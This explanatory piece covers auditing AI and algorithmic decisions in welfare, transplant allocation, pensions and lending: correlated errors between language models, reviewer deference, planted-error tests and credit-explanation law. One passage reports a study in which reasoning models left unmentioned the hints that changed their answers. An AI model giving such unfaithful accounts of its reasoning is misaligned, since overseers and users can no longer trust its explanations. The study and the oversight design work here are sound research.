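Amsterdam tested for bias before launch and still ended up with a biased system. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw jointly reported in June 2025 on the city's attempt to build a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The model, called Smart Check, was trained on past investigations, so its target was what investigators had found in the files they chose to open, which isn't the same as fraud among all applicants.

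The city compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups. The first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, even though nationality wasn't one of its inputs. Developers reduced the gap by giving some past cases more weight than others in the training data. The city then tried the model on real applications in 2023.

In live use a gap reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Reweighting had corrected a pattern in old cases that new applicants didn't follow closely enough. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city abandoned the pilot that year and kept its human process.

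The live comparison by group exposed the reversal, which an institution that tests only before launch would have missed. But such comparisons need enough cases. If a model wrongly flags 50 of 500 people in one group, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 13%, so a short pilot can establish only large gaps between groups.

### The UK liver-allocation score

Since 2018 the UK has used a transplant benefit score to help decide which patient is offered a donated liver. The score estimates how many more days a patient would live over the next five years with a transplant than without one. Maximising the benefit from scarce organs is a reasonable aim, but the five-year limit leaves out most of the extra life a young patient stands to gain.

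Suppose a 35-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live six months without one and 12 years with one. The transplant would give the younger patient 29 more years and the older patient 11.5. If only the first five years count, the gains are 4 and 4.5 years respectively, so the older patient ranks first.

Attia and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, showed the effect by comparing scores across ages for patients whose liver disease was equally severe on standard measures. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49. Predicted survival with a transplant was nearly 1,600 days in both groups, because neither prediction could exceed five years. The scores differed because the model predicted that the older patients would survive 263 days without a transplant and the younger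 patients 861.

If those predictions are right, some priority for older patients reflects real urgency. The researchers doubt they are fully right, because follow-up was limited and the waiting-list data have biases. The scheme has also had a benefit, since short-term deaths on the waiting list fell after its introduction. But that result can't settle the dispute over the target, because it doesn't include how long patients live after a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, was still using the five-year limit in late 2024.

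## Getting an independent second opinion

An institution's own checks can contain the same mistakes as the AI adviser they test. If a pension scheme's answer key and its adviser both use last year's contribution limit, replies based on that limit will pass. A second opinion on the same case, from another model or person who hasn't seen the first recommendation, gives the scheme a chance to notice the error. But two advisers can also share a mistake, and then their agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

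### What makes an opinion independent

Advisers who see the first answer tend to move towards it. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested this in language models with 8,868 analyst reports on companies. Each report opened with the analyst's rating of the shares as bullish, neutral or bearish. GPT-5 reached the same rating as the analyst 87.4% of the time when that sentence was removed and 94.6% when it was left in. When the rating was replaced with a false one, GPT-5 adopted the false rating 33.5% of the time. It had disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases when it saw no rating, so the false rating must account for most of the 33.5%. Other models adopted the false rating between 11% and 60% of the time.

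A second adviser also needs the original facts, from the member's own messages and the payroll record. Suppose a member mentions an $8,000 credit card debt, and the AI adviser omits it from its summary of her case. A second adviser who reads only the summary will probably approve extra pension contributions, because they make sense for someone without debts.

Two advisers from one supplier may share a model, training data or reference documents. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. The study covered only one vendor, so it doesn't show how much a different one would have helped. Changing the supplier isn't enough if the data stay the same. For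 example, a rival credit score trained on the lender's own past loans is based on no more information than the current one about the applicants the lender refused.

A reviewer who works for the company that sells the affiliate's fund has an incentive to approve it, even if she understands the case well.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose the pension scheme gets a second recommendation on all 20,000 of its cases, and each adviser is wrong in a share *p* of them. If their errors have correlation *r*, the share of cases that both get wrong is

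*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap expected from chance alone. The second is the extra overlap from correlation, where *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance when an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. With *p* at 5%, each adviser makes 1,000 errors.

| Correlation *r* | Both wrong | Advisers disagree | First adviser's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,900 | 950 |
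| 0.2 | 240 | 1,520 | 760 |
| 0.5 | 525 | 950 | 475 |
| 0.8 | 810 | 380 | 190 |

The table assumes that two correct answers always match and that two wrong ones do too. This is true of any yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. But two wrong portfolios can differ. One adviser might wrongly recommend all cash and the other a single company's shares, and their disagreement would flag the case. Two sound portfolios can also differ, so the scheme should count a disagreement only when the gap exceeds a set tolerance, such as 15 percentage points in the equity allocation.

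A manager who sees 950 disagreements instead of 1,900 cannot tell from the count alone whether the two advisers are accurate or make the same mistakes. Two independent advisers that each err in 2.4% of cases would disagree about 950 times and share only about 12 errors. Two advisers that each err in 5% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, would also disagree about 950 times but share 525 errors. Agreement between the second pair still lowers the error rate, from 5% overall to 2.8% in the cases where they agree. If their errors were independent, that rate would be 0.3%.

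The scheme can tell these situations apart by running its 400 reference cases through both advisers, because it knows which answers break a hard rule. If each adviser fails 20 cases, they would share about one failure if their failures were independent, and about ten if their failures had a correlation of 0.5.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On 14,042 questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

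These percentages measure how often shared errors match and aren't values of *r*. The table above assumes that shared errors always match. At 60%, 315 of the 525 shared errors would stay hidden and the other 210 would show up as disagreements. Matching can be more common than that, as in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

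Several other studies measure the correlation itself on different tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two replies. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) covers everyday calculations, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough estimates of quantities, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts of events.

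| Source | Models | Average or range of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges built from five small open-weight models | 0.21 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 |
| *The ORCA Benchmark* | Five models, 500 problems | 0.38–0.65 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15 small models | 0.64–0.83 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 568 questions | 0.77 |

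The calculation problems are closest to a pension adviser's work. The forecasting figure is probably a poor guide, because two excellent forecasters working separately will still err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. In the study of rough estimates, a few extremely large or small quantities inflate the figure of 0.83, and measures that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67.

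Better models seem to share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for company and model size, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar trend across 130 models. In the work by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models were right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The number of independent opinions that *n* correlated ones are worth is roughly

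*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

For three models with *r* at 0.56, this is about 1.4.

Choosing a different supplier reduces the overlap only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by 2 percentage points on one set of questions and 7 on the other. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. A second supplier is still worthwhile because it is less likely to profit from the same funds or to change its model on the same day.

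They also found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, but the small models were wrong in about 34% of cases, which makes them poor second advisers despite the low correlation. On yes-or-no decisions, the pension scheme's adviser would share about 485 errors with a model that bad, hardly fewer than the 525 it would share with a strong but correlated one. It would also disagree with the small model about 6,800 times, so the scheme would spend most of its effort on the small model's mistakes.

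### Unanimous and wrong

Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. On 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Full agreement is stronger evidence than a majority, though less so on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports tests on medical questions with eight candidate answers each. All eight agreed on 55–59% of the questions in three standard sets, and 13–22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Models can also agree with each other more than with qualified people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 maths tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76–0.78 with one another and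 0.52–0.60 with the consensus of human raters.

Asking a model to be more critical may not help. In the medical study, telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving them retrieved documents containing arguments against the answer overturned 14–27% of the wrong answers and 3–6% of the right ones. An institution that wants a language model to challenge a recommendation should therefore give it the current tax rules and plan documents instead of just telling it to look for faults.

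### Hard questions or similar models

Some researchers doubt that models resemble one another so closely. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that any two advisers will tend to fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones. After adjusting for each question's difficulty, they found that most of the excess correlation disappeared and some turned slightly negative. One of the three also worked on the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues.

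Their adjustment has a weakness. They estimated a question's difficulty from how many models got it wrong, so the method mistakes a blind spot shared by all the models for a hard question. They demonstrated this themselves when they analysed OpenAI's models alone. The models looked unrelated, and the correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models. Hossain and colleagues instead estimated difficulty from the small models' errors, and the correlation between leading models on one dataset barely moved, from 0.465 to 0.467.

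Whether 525 shared errors come from hard cases or similar training, they stay hidden and do the same harm, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. If the cases are hard for every language model, switching to another model won't help, and the institution needs a calculator or a person.

Some research also supports checking one model against others. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested four models from different companies, each answering separately. All four gave the same wrong answer to 0–4% of maths questions, 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions in a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. On one maths competition, the most common answer across models was right 57% of the time, compared with 37% for the most common answer from repeated runs of a single model.

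Liu attributes the result to wrong answers differing in maths, where there are countless ways to be wrong, and coinciding in multiple choice, where there are few. Retirement advice probably contains both kinds of question. Two models that each miscalculate compound interest will seldom get the same figure, but they will both give last year's contribution limit if that is the one they learned.

### Choosing who gives the second opinion

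The costs below are round figures for illustration.

| Second opinion | Cost | What it catches best | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language model | $0.05 a case | Slips, ignored facts, odd recommendations | Outdated facts and rules of thumb both models learned |
| Rule-based calculator | $25,000 a year for any number of cases | Wrong limits, fees and sums | Anything outside its rules, such as a divorce |
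| Qualified person | $50 a case (half an hour) | Unsuitable advice, questions the adviser should have asked | Small biases spread across many cases |
| Outside auditor | $60,000 a year, including 200 cases | Conflicts of interest, missing records, checks that staff skipped | Rare errors, and anything that can't wait a year |

Suppose 400 of the AI adviser's 1,000 errors involve limits, fees or sums. The calculator could catch nearly all of them, at about $63 each. Its errors should be largely independent of the language model's, as long as it takes the member's age and pay from payroll. If it uses figures that the AI adviser extracted from the conversation, a misread salary will cause errors in both.

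Running a second language model on 20,000 cases costs $1,000, but most of the expense comes from having someone find out which adviser was right when the two disagree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a person would have to review 950 disagreements at a cost of $47,500. That would expose 475 of the first adviser's errors, at about $100 each. Reviewing 1,000 random cases would cost about as much and find only 50 errors, at $1,000 each. But about 26 of those 50 would be errors that the second model also made, which a review of disagreements would miss.

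The auditor is too expensive to use for finding individual errors. An auditor who samples 200 cases would miss a fault that affects one case in 1,000 about four times out of five. The institution hires an auditor for access and independence. An auditor can examine what the supplier earns from each fund, and can report that the head of member services ignored three bad benchmarks.

A sensible combination is to run the calculator on every case, use a second model to pick out cases for a person to review, and have an auditor examine the whole arrangement once a year.

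### What second opinions do to people's decisions

A second opinion is useful only if the person making the decision uses it well, and the experiments are discouraging. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had online workers judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the recommendations of an AI model that judged 15 of the reviews correctly, and some also saw another worker's judgement. In the first experiment, with 428 people, those who saw second opinions accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations but rejected more of its right ones. Their accuracy did not change significantly. A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or from another AI.

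The researchers think the opinions failed to help partly because they often contradicted the AI when it was right. In a third experiment with 336 people, some could request a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who did accepted fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who chose to ask may also have been more careful to begin with.

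The median worker finished the whole first experiment in 176 seconds, or less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words, so most can't have read closely. The results may carry over better to a loan officer with two minutes per application than to a pension adviser with half an hour.

### Deference and its opposite

Experts with more at stake can also defer to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to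 45.5% among the most experienced.

Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that explanations from the AI don't reliably help. A reviewer who can see the tax table and the member's payroll record on the same screen should therefore be less likely to approve a wrong limit. Deference can also spread bias. In a University of Washington experiment covered in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people choosing between equally qualified job candidates mirrored the biased suggestions of a simulated AI.

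The largest study of oversight in lending is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It tested 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to lend to or hire. The applicants were real people who had already played a game about repaying money or taken a timed addition test, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

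A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans, but with the generic AI, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. Human oversight therefore didn't prevent the biased AI from changing who was chosen, even though the professionals knew about the bias.

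Yet even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, these people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, although the researchers had no separate test data and may have overestimated its accuracy. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, calls this algorithm aversion and reports that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

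The two patterns are compatible because an AI can bias a group's choices even if individuals in the group reject much of its good advice. The radiologists may have deferred more because they had come to trust the AI after a run of correct suggestions, while the bankers received no feedback on whether it was right. An institution can't assume it knows which error its own reviewers tend to make, so it has to measure how often they accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

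### Choosing which cases to review

The pension scheme can send its reviewers three groups of cases. It sends all 950 disagreements between its two models, because half of them contain an error by the AI adviser. It adds 500 cases drawn at random from the 19,050 on which the models agree, since only these can reveal shared errors. Before any money moves, it also sends 150 high-stakes cases, such as those of members who are about to transfer more than $250,000 or who retire within a year. At half an hour each, the 1,600 reviews take 800 hours and cost $80,000, or $4 per recommendation by the adviser.

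The scheme has to record why it chose each case, or the results will mislead. Suppose the reviewers find 475 errors among the disagreements and 14 in the random sample. Adding these together suggests that 34% of the adviser's recommendations are wrong. The correct calculation scales up the random sample:

475 + 19,050 × (14 / 500) ≈ 1,008

That is 5% of 20,000. The sample of agreed cases also directly tests whether the advisers miss the same errors. It contained 14 errors, whereas two independent advisers with the same error rate would have produced only one or two. The sample is small, so the true number of shared errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 320 to 890.

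The lender can use the same approach, treating applicants near the cutoff as its high-stakes group. Its random sample should include refusals as well as approvals, since a reviewer can still check whether the officer or the software misread a refused applicant's income.

### Answering first, and planted errors

The reviewer should read the original facts and record her own recommendation before she sees the AI's, then make a final decision once she has seen it. None of the experiments above tested this order directly, but the mammogram study and the one with false analyst ratings both suggest that seeing a wrong answer first makes people's judgments worse. This order takes longer than approving a finished reply, which is a reason to review fewer cases and review each one properly.

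This order also produces useful data, because the log now holds her first answer, the AI's recommendation and her final answer. To learn whether she is paying attention, the institution needs cases where it knows the AI is wrong. Staff can plant them in her queue by altering sound recommendations, as they do to test a grading model. Suppose the scheme plants 40 in a year:

| What the reviewer did | Planted errors |
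|---|---|
| Gave the right answer first and kept it | 30 |
| Gave the right answer first, then switched to the AI's wrong one | 6 |
| Gave a wrong answer from the start and accepted the AI's | 4 |

The six switches are deference, which might be remedied by requiring her to write down a reason before changing her mind. The other four are gaps in knowledge, which call for training or a calculator. Overall she caught 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86%. If she catches real errors at that rate, the random sample in which she found 14 probably contained about 19.

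Planted errors should resemble real ones. The best source is past failures, such as using last year's limit, overlooking a debt or recommending a fund the plan doesn't offer. If every planted error is glaring, like advice to put everything in one company's shares, reviewers will score better than they would on real errors. Planted errors should also make up only a small share of the queue, because real errors are rarer than the 12 in 40 that the radiologists faced, and people may pay less attention when nearly everything they see is correct.

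Reviewers should know that the institution plants errors but not which cases contain them. The software must mark each planted case in a way reviewers can't see and block it from reaching a member. If reviewers were rewarded only for catching planted errors, one who rejected everything would get a perfect score, so the scheme must also count the sound recommendations each reviewer rejects.

### Keeping a record of overrides

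An override record should include the reviewer's first answer, her final decision, the fact she based it on and, later, the outcome. The reason should be something anyone can check, such as "Payslip shows $4,100 a month, not $1,400", rather than "Did not feel right". Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving people guidance on when to override and a way to justify their overrides. The bankers and recruiters they interviewed had asked for such guidance. A lender might allow an override when the officer has a relevant fact that the score leaves out, such as a signed job offer, and forbid one based on her impression of the applicant's character.

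Overrides can bring back a bias that the institution removed from its model, so staff should compare override rates by group. In the earlier fairness example, the lender refused 2,700 applicants in group A and 1,300 in group B. Suppose the score produced those refusals, and officers then approve 270 of the refused applicants in group A (10%) and 65 in group B (5%). Refused applicants in group A are twice as likely to have the decision reversed. Yet the overall approval rates become 67.6% and 50.6%, so the adverse impact ratio stays at about 0.75 and the usual fairness report would show no change.

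Repayments show whether the officers' judgement adds anything to the score. If loans approved by override default at 4%, below the lender's break-even rate of about 6%, the officers are using information that the score leaves out. If they default at 12%, the loans are losing money. The comparison works only for overrides that approve a loan.

The override rate is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who never overrides may have an excellent adviser or may not be reading the cases. Her record on planted errors helps distinguish the two.

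### Settling disagreements

Some disputes can be settled by looking up the answer. If the AI adviser gives a contribution limit of $32,500 and the reviewer gives $35,750, someone should check the tax rules and the plan documents. Asking a third language model and accepting the majority answer could make things worse, since two models with the same outdated figure would form a majority against the correct one.

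Matters of judgement need a third person who has no stake in the result. That rules out the AI adviser's owner and the reviewer's manager, who may side with the reviewer out of loyalty. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. If the institution profits from what is in dispute, such as an expensive fund, the third person should therefore come from outside the institution.

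She should get the original facts and both recommendations, in random order and without labels showing which came from the AI. The scheme may have to reduce both to the same short form, such as a contribution rate, a list of funds and two sentences of reasons, because the style of a full reply would reveal which one the AI wrote. She can choose either one, reject both, or decide that both are suitable, which will be common when one recommends 60% in shares and the other 75%.

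Suppose 60 cases a year reach her, and she backs the AI adviser in 35, the reviewer in 10 and both in 15. The reviewer is probably rejecting too much sound advice and needs clearer guidance on what counts as suitable. If she instead backed the reviewer in 35 and the AI adviser in 10, the scheme would have 35 confirmed errors of judgement by its AI adviser, and it should add versions of them to the next benchmark.

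## What savers and applicants can check for themselves

Savers and applicants know their own pay, debts and plans, so they can catch some of an AI adviser's errors sooner than any reviewer, but they are much less able to judge the recommendation itself.

### What one person can verify

| Question | Where she can look |
|---|---|
| Are the facts about her right? | Payslip, plan statement, credit report |
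| What does the fund charge? | The plan's fee disclosure |
| Is the tax limit right? | The tax authority's website |
| Is the provider authorised? | The regulator's public register |
| Does the reason for a refusal match her record? | The lender's notice and her credit report |
| Is the recommended allocation good? | Nowhere, though she can rule out some bad ones |
| Do similar people get the same treatment? | Nowhere, because that takes data on many cases |

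Personal experience misleads people most on the last question. Suppose a lender approves 64% of group A and 48% of group B, as in the earlier fairness example. A refused applicant from group B asks ten friends in each group whether they were approved. Even if her friends are typical applicants, those in group B will have been approved at least as often as those in group A in about three such comparisons out of ten. The lender can easily measure the gap from a month's applications.

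### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and Sanz-Cruzado, 2025) reports a laboratory study with 64 participants. The language models often matched human advisers at finding out what a client wanted, but struggled when the client's wishes conflicted. When a model misunderstood what the client wanted, its advice had little effect or steered the client towards unsuitable investments. Participants did not seem to notice the quality of the advice. They trusted models with an extroverted personality more and were more satisfied with them, although those models gave worse advice.

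With 64 people in two equal groups, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or larger, so participants may still have noticed quality slightly. The preference for the worse adviser is harder to dismiss because it showed up despite the small sample.

*First Impressions Matter* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) found that people more often followed a human adviser who gave good advice before bad advice. An adviser who is right on an easy topic earns trust that carries over to a hard one. A chatbot that correctly explains compound interest could gain the same trust before it recommends a portfolio. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

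A saver's impression of an adviser is therefore a poor test of its advice. She needs checks whose results don't depend on how convincing the reply sounds.

### Five checks for a saver

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the adviser to list the facts it used, and correct them | Misread or invented facts | Facts it lists but ignores |
| Ask again in a new chat with one fact changed | A fact that has no effect, or far too much | Advice that is wrong for everyone |
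| Ask what would reverse the advice | Assumptions she doesn't share | Influences the adviser leaves out |
| Look up limits, fees, taxes and the provider's authorisation at an official source | Wrong figures, unauthorised firms | Poor judgement based on correct figures |
| Before any irreversible step, ask a qualified person who gains nothing from the choice | Unsuitable advice, conflicts of interest | Anything she doesn't tell that person |

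She should do the second step in a new chat, because an earlier answer in the same chat may influence the model to repeat it. She should first ask the original question twice, since some models give different answers even when the facts stay the same. The wording should be neutral, because a leading question such as "Shouldn't I take the cash?" can steer the answer.

If a saver asks a chatbot why it gave its advice, the explanation may leave out whatever actually changed the answer. A language model produces the explanation the same way as the rest of its reply, as text that plausibly follows from the conversation. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by slipping hints into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.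 Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a saver cannot tell from one reply whether the model has done so.

Asking what would reverse the advice is more useful because she can test the answer. If the answer is that poor health would change the recommendation, she can open a new chat, mention poor health and see whether the recommendation changes.

### An example: a pension for life or a lump sum

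A single woman of 65 has a letter from a former employer offering her either $1,400 a month for life, with no increases for inflation, or one payment of $220,000. She gives a chatbot the details, and it recommends the lump sum.

She asks the chatbot which facts it used and finds that it has her pension as $1,040 a month instead of $1,400. The mistake matters because, if she invested the $220,000 lump sum and earned 5% a year after fees, she could draw $1,040 a month for about 41 years but $1,400 for only about 21. She corrects the figure, but the chatbot still recommends the lump sum.

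Next she opens a new chat and adds that she is in excellent health and that both her parents lived to 95. A long life makes a lifelong pension more valuable, so the advice should at least lean further towards it. The chatbot again recommends the lump sum, in nearly the same words. She tries twice more with the same result, which suggests the chatbot gives little weight to how long she is likely to live.

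She then asks what would reverse the advice. The chatbot replies that it would recommend the pension if she expected to earn less than 8% a year. At 8% the money would never run out, but at 5% it would run out when she was 86, and at 3% when she was 81. To pay her $1,400 a month until 95, the lump sum would have to earn about 6.8% every year after fees. She could hope to earn that only by holding mostly shares, and poor returns in the first decade could still make the money run out early. The recommendation depends on an optimistic assumption that she had no reason to accept.

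The chatbot also left out tax rules that are on the website of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. If the employer's plan pays the money to her directly, it must withhold 20%, or $44,000, for federal income tax, and the payment generally counts as income for that year. A direct transfer to an individual retirement account avoids the withholding and postpones the tax until she takes money out.

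She usually can't undo this choice, so she should get an opinion from a person before signing. An adviser who charges 1% a year on the money he manages would earn $2,200 in the first year if she took the lump sum and nothing if she kept the pension. A planner who charges a fixed fee would earn the same either way. A second chatbot is a poor substitute because different models often share errors. She should show the planner the employer's letter instead of the chatbot's summary, which might still contain the wrong pension.

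None of these checks shows that the pension is better. If she has a serious illness or large debts, she might be right to take the lump sum.

### US notices of reasons for refusing credit

Unlike a saver, an applicant who is refused credit has a legal right to reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. This duty is in the Act itself, so the 2026 changes to Regulation B didn't remove it. Telling her that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score" isn't specific enough. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually used, and according to the regulation's official commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help.

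If the lender relied on a credit report, a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to name the credit bureau. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report, and she can dispute any errors in it. The bureau's name is the most useful part of the notice for checking the decision, because it lets her compare the stated reason with the record behind it. For example, if the stated reason is a missed payment, she may find that the report lists it under an account she never opened.

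The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit are less precise than they look. Suppose a lender uses a points score with a pass mark of 75, and an applicant gets 60. To find its main reasons for refusing her, the lender compares her points for each factor with an average, and the reasons can change depending on which average it chooses.

| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of applicants who barely passed |
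|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 (15 more) | 24 (4 more) |
| Time in current job | 10 | 22 (12 more) | 20 (10 more) |
| Income | 30 | 38 (8 more) | 33 (3 more) |

Her main problem is payment history when she is compared with all applicants, but her short time in the job when she is compared with those who barely passed. The official commentary accepts both methods. An applicant who wants to know what to improve would learn more from the second comparison, but with either method, fixing the main problem might not have got her the loan.

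### The EU right to an explanation

EU data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. It also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made this right much more useful to people refused credit.

The first ruling, in December 2023, involved SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. The bureau told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau could have avoided the duty to explain the score because it hadn't decided on the loan, and the bank couldn't have explained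 a score it hadn't calculated.

An applicant can rarely find out how strongly a lender relied on a score, but the lender's override log shows it. If loan officers override the score in 1% of cases, the lender will struggle to argue that they decide independently.

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that an adequate explanation might show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

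The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain a decision merely by claiming trade secrecy, and that national law can't exclude the right to an explanation as a general rule. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the applicant's interest against the company's. This is a reasonable compromise, because an applicant needs to know what happened in her own case, but someone with the full formula could use it to manipulate the score. She still has to trust the authority or court to examine what she can't see.

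### What a usable explanation contains

One applicant in the invented lender's log, described earlier, had an income of $48,000, debts of $9,000 and one missed payment. The model estimated her chance of default at 7.1%. Suppose the lender's cutoff is 6%. To give her a usable explanation, the lender would list those facts, tell her where it got each one, and explain that the missed payment counted most against her. It would add that without the missed payment her estimated risk would have been 5.2%, low enough for approval, while paying her debts down to $6,000 would have reduced it only to 6.4%. It would also tell her how to correct the record and how to get the decision reviewed by someone with the power to reverse it.

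With this explanation, she knows to check the missed payment first and not to expect approval after paying off $3,000. If a lender reported only the effect of a large pay rise, the explanation would be true but of little use to her. Explanations should therefore cover the facts most likely to be wrong and those she can realistically change. They don't guarantee approval, because the model or cutoff may change before she reapplies.

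More explanation doesn't always help people find mistakes. An FCA research note, *Credit Where Credit is Due*, tested ways of explaining AI-assisted credit decisions to consumers. The explanations affected people's ability to spot errors, but the effect depended on whether the error was in the data or in how the algorithm used it. A lender should test its own notices by planting a wrong fact in sample cases and counting how many readers find it.

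### The Mills Review on trust and redress

People who ask a general-purpose chatbot about their pensions have no comparable right to reasons and, in the UK, often have no formal way to get compensation. About 26% of UK consumers still trust such tools for financial advice, according to Mills. Among people who already use AI, 75% trust it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trust it to avoid misleading information. That caution is sensible, though a clear explanation can make a misleading claim harder to notice. Mills classes 7% of consumers as over-reliant, meaning they have little confidence in their own ability to use AI but tend to accept what it tells them.

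A client of an authorised UK firm can take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports a survey in which consumers were told about someone getting investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool, and only 40% recognised that there was no formal route to redress. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* applies this figure to people who use AI for advice, but the survey covered consumers generally. In the FCA's July survey of investors, 44% of younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated.

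Mills recommended that the FCA consider a review of general-purpose models outside its perimeter, the boundary around activities that need its authorisation. He wanted the review finished within three to six months, so by early January 2027. The review would examine how people use these tools, what harm they cause and when a conversation becomes regulated advice. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave the boundary where it is.

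### The regulator's response so far

The FCA has mostly promised to make the boundary clearer. It already had a policy of relying on existing frameworks rather than adding AI-specific rules. On October 13, 2026, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that it wasn't seeking new powers yet. He accepted that the perimeter may eventually have to shift, but said this was a question for society and Parliament, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

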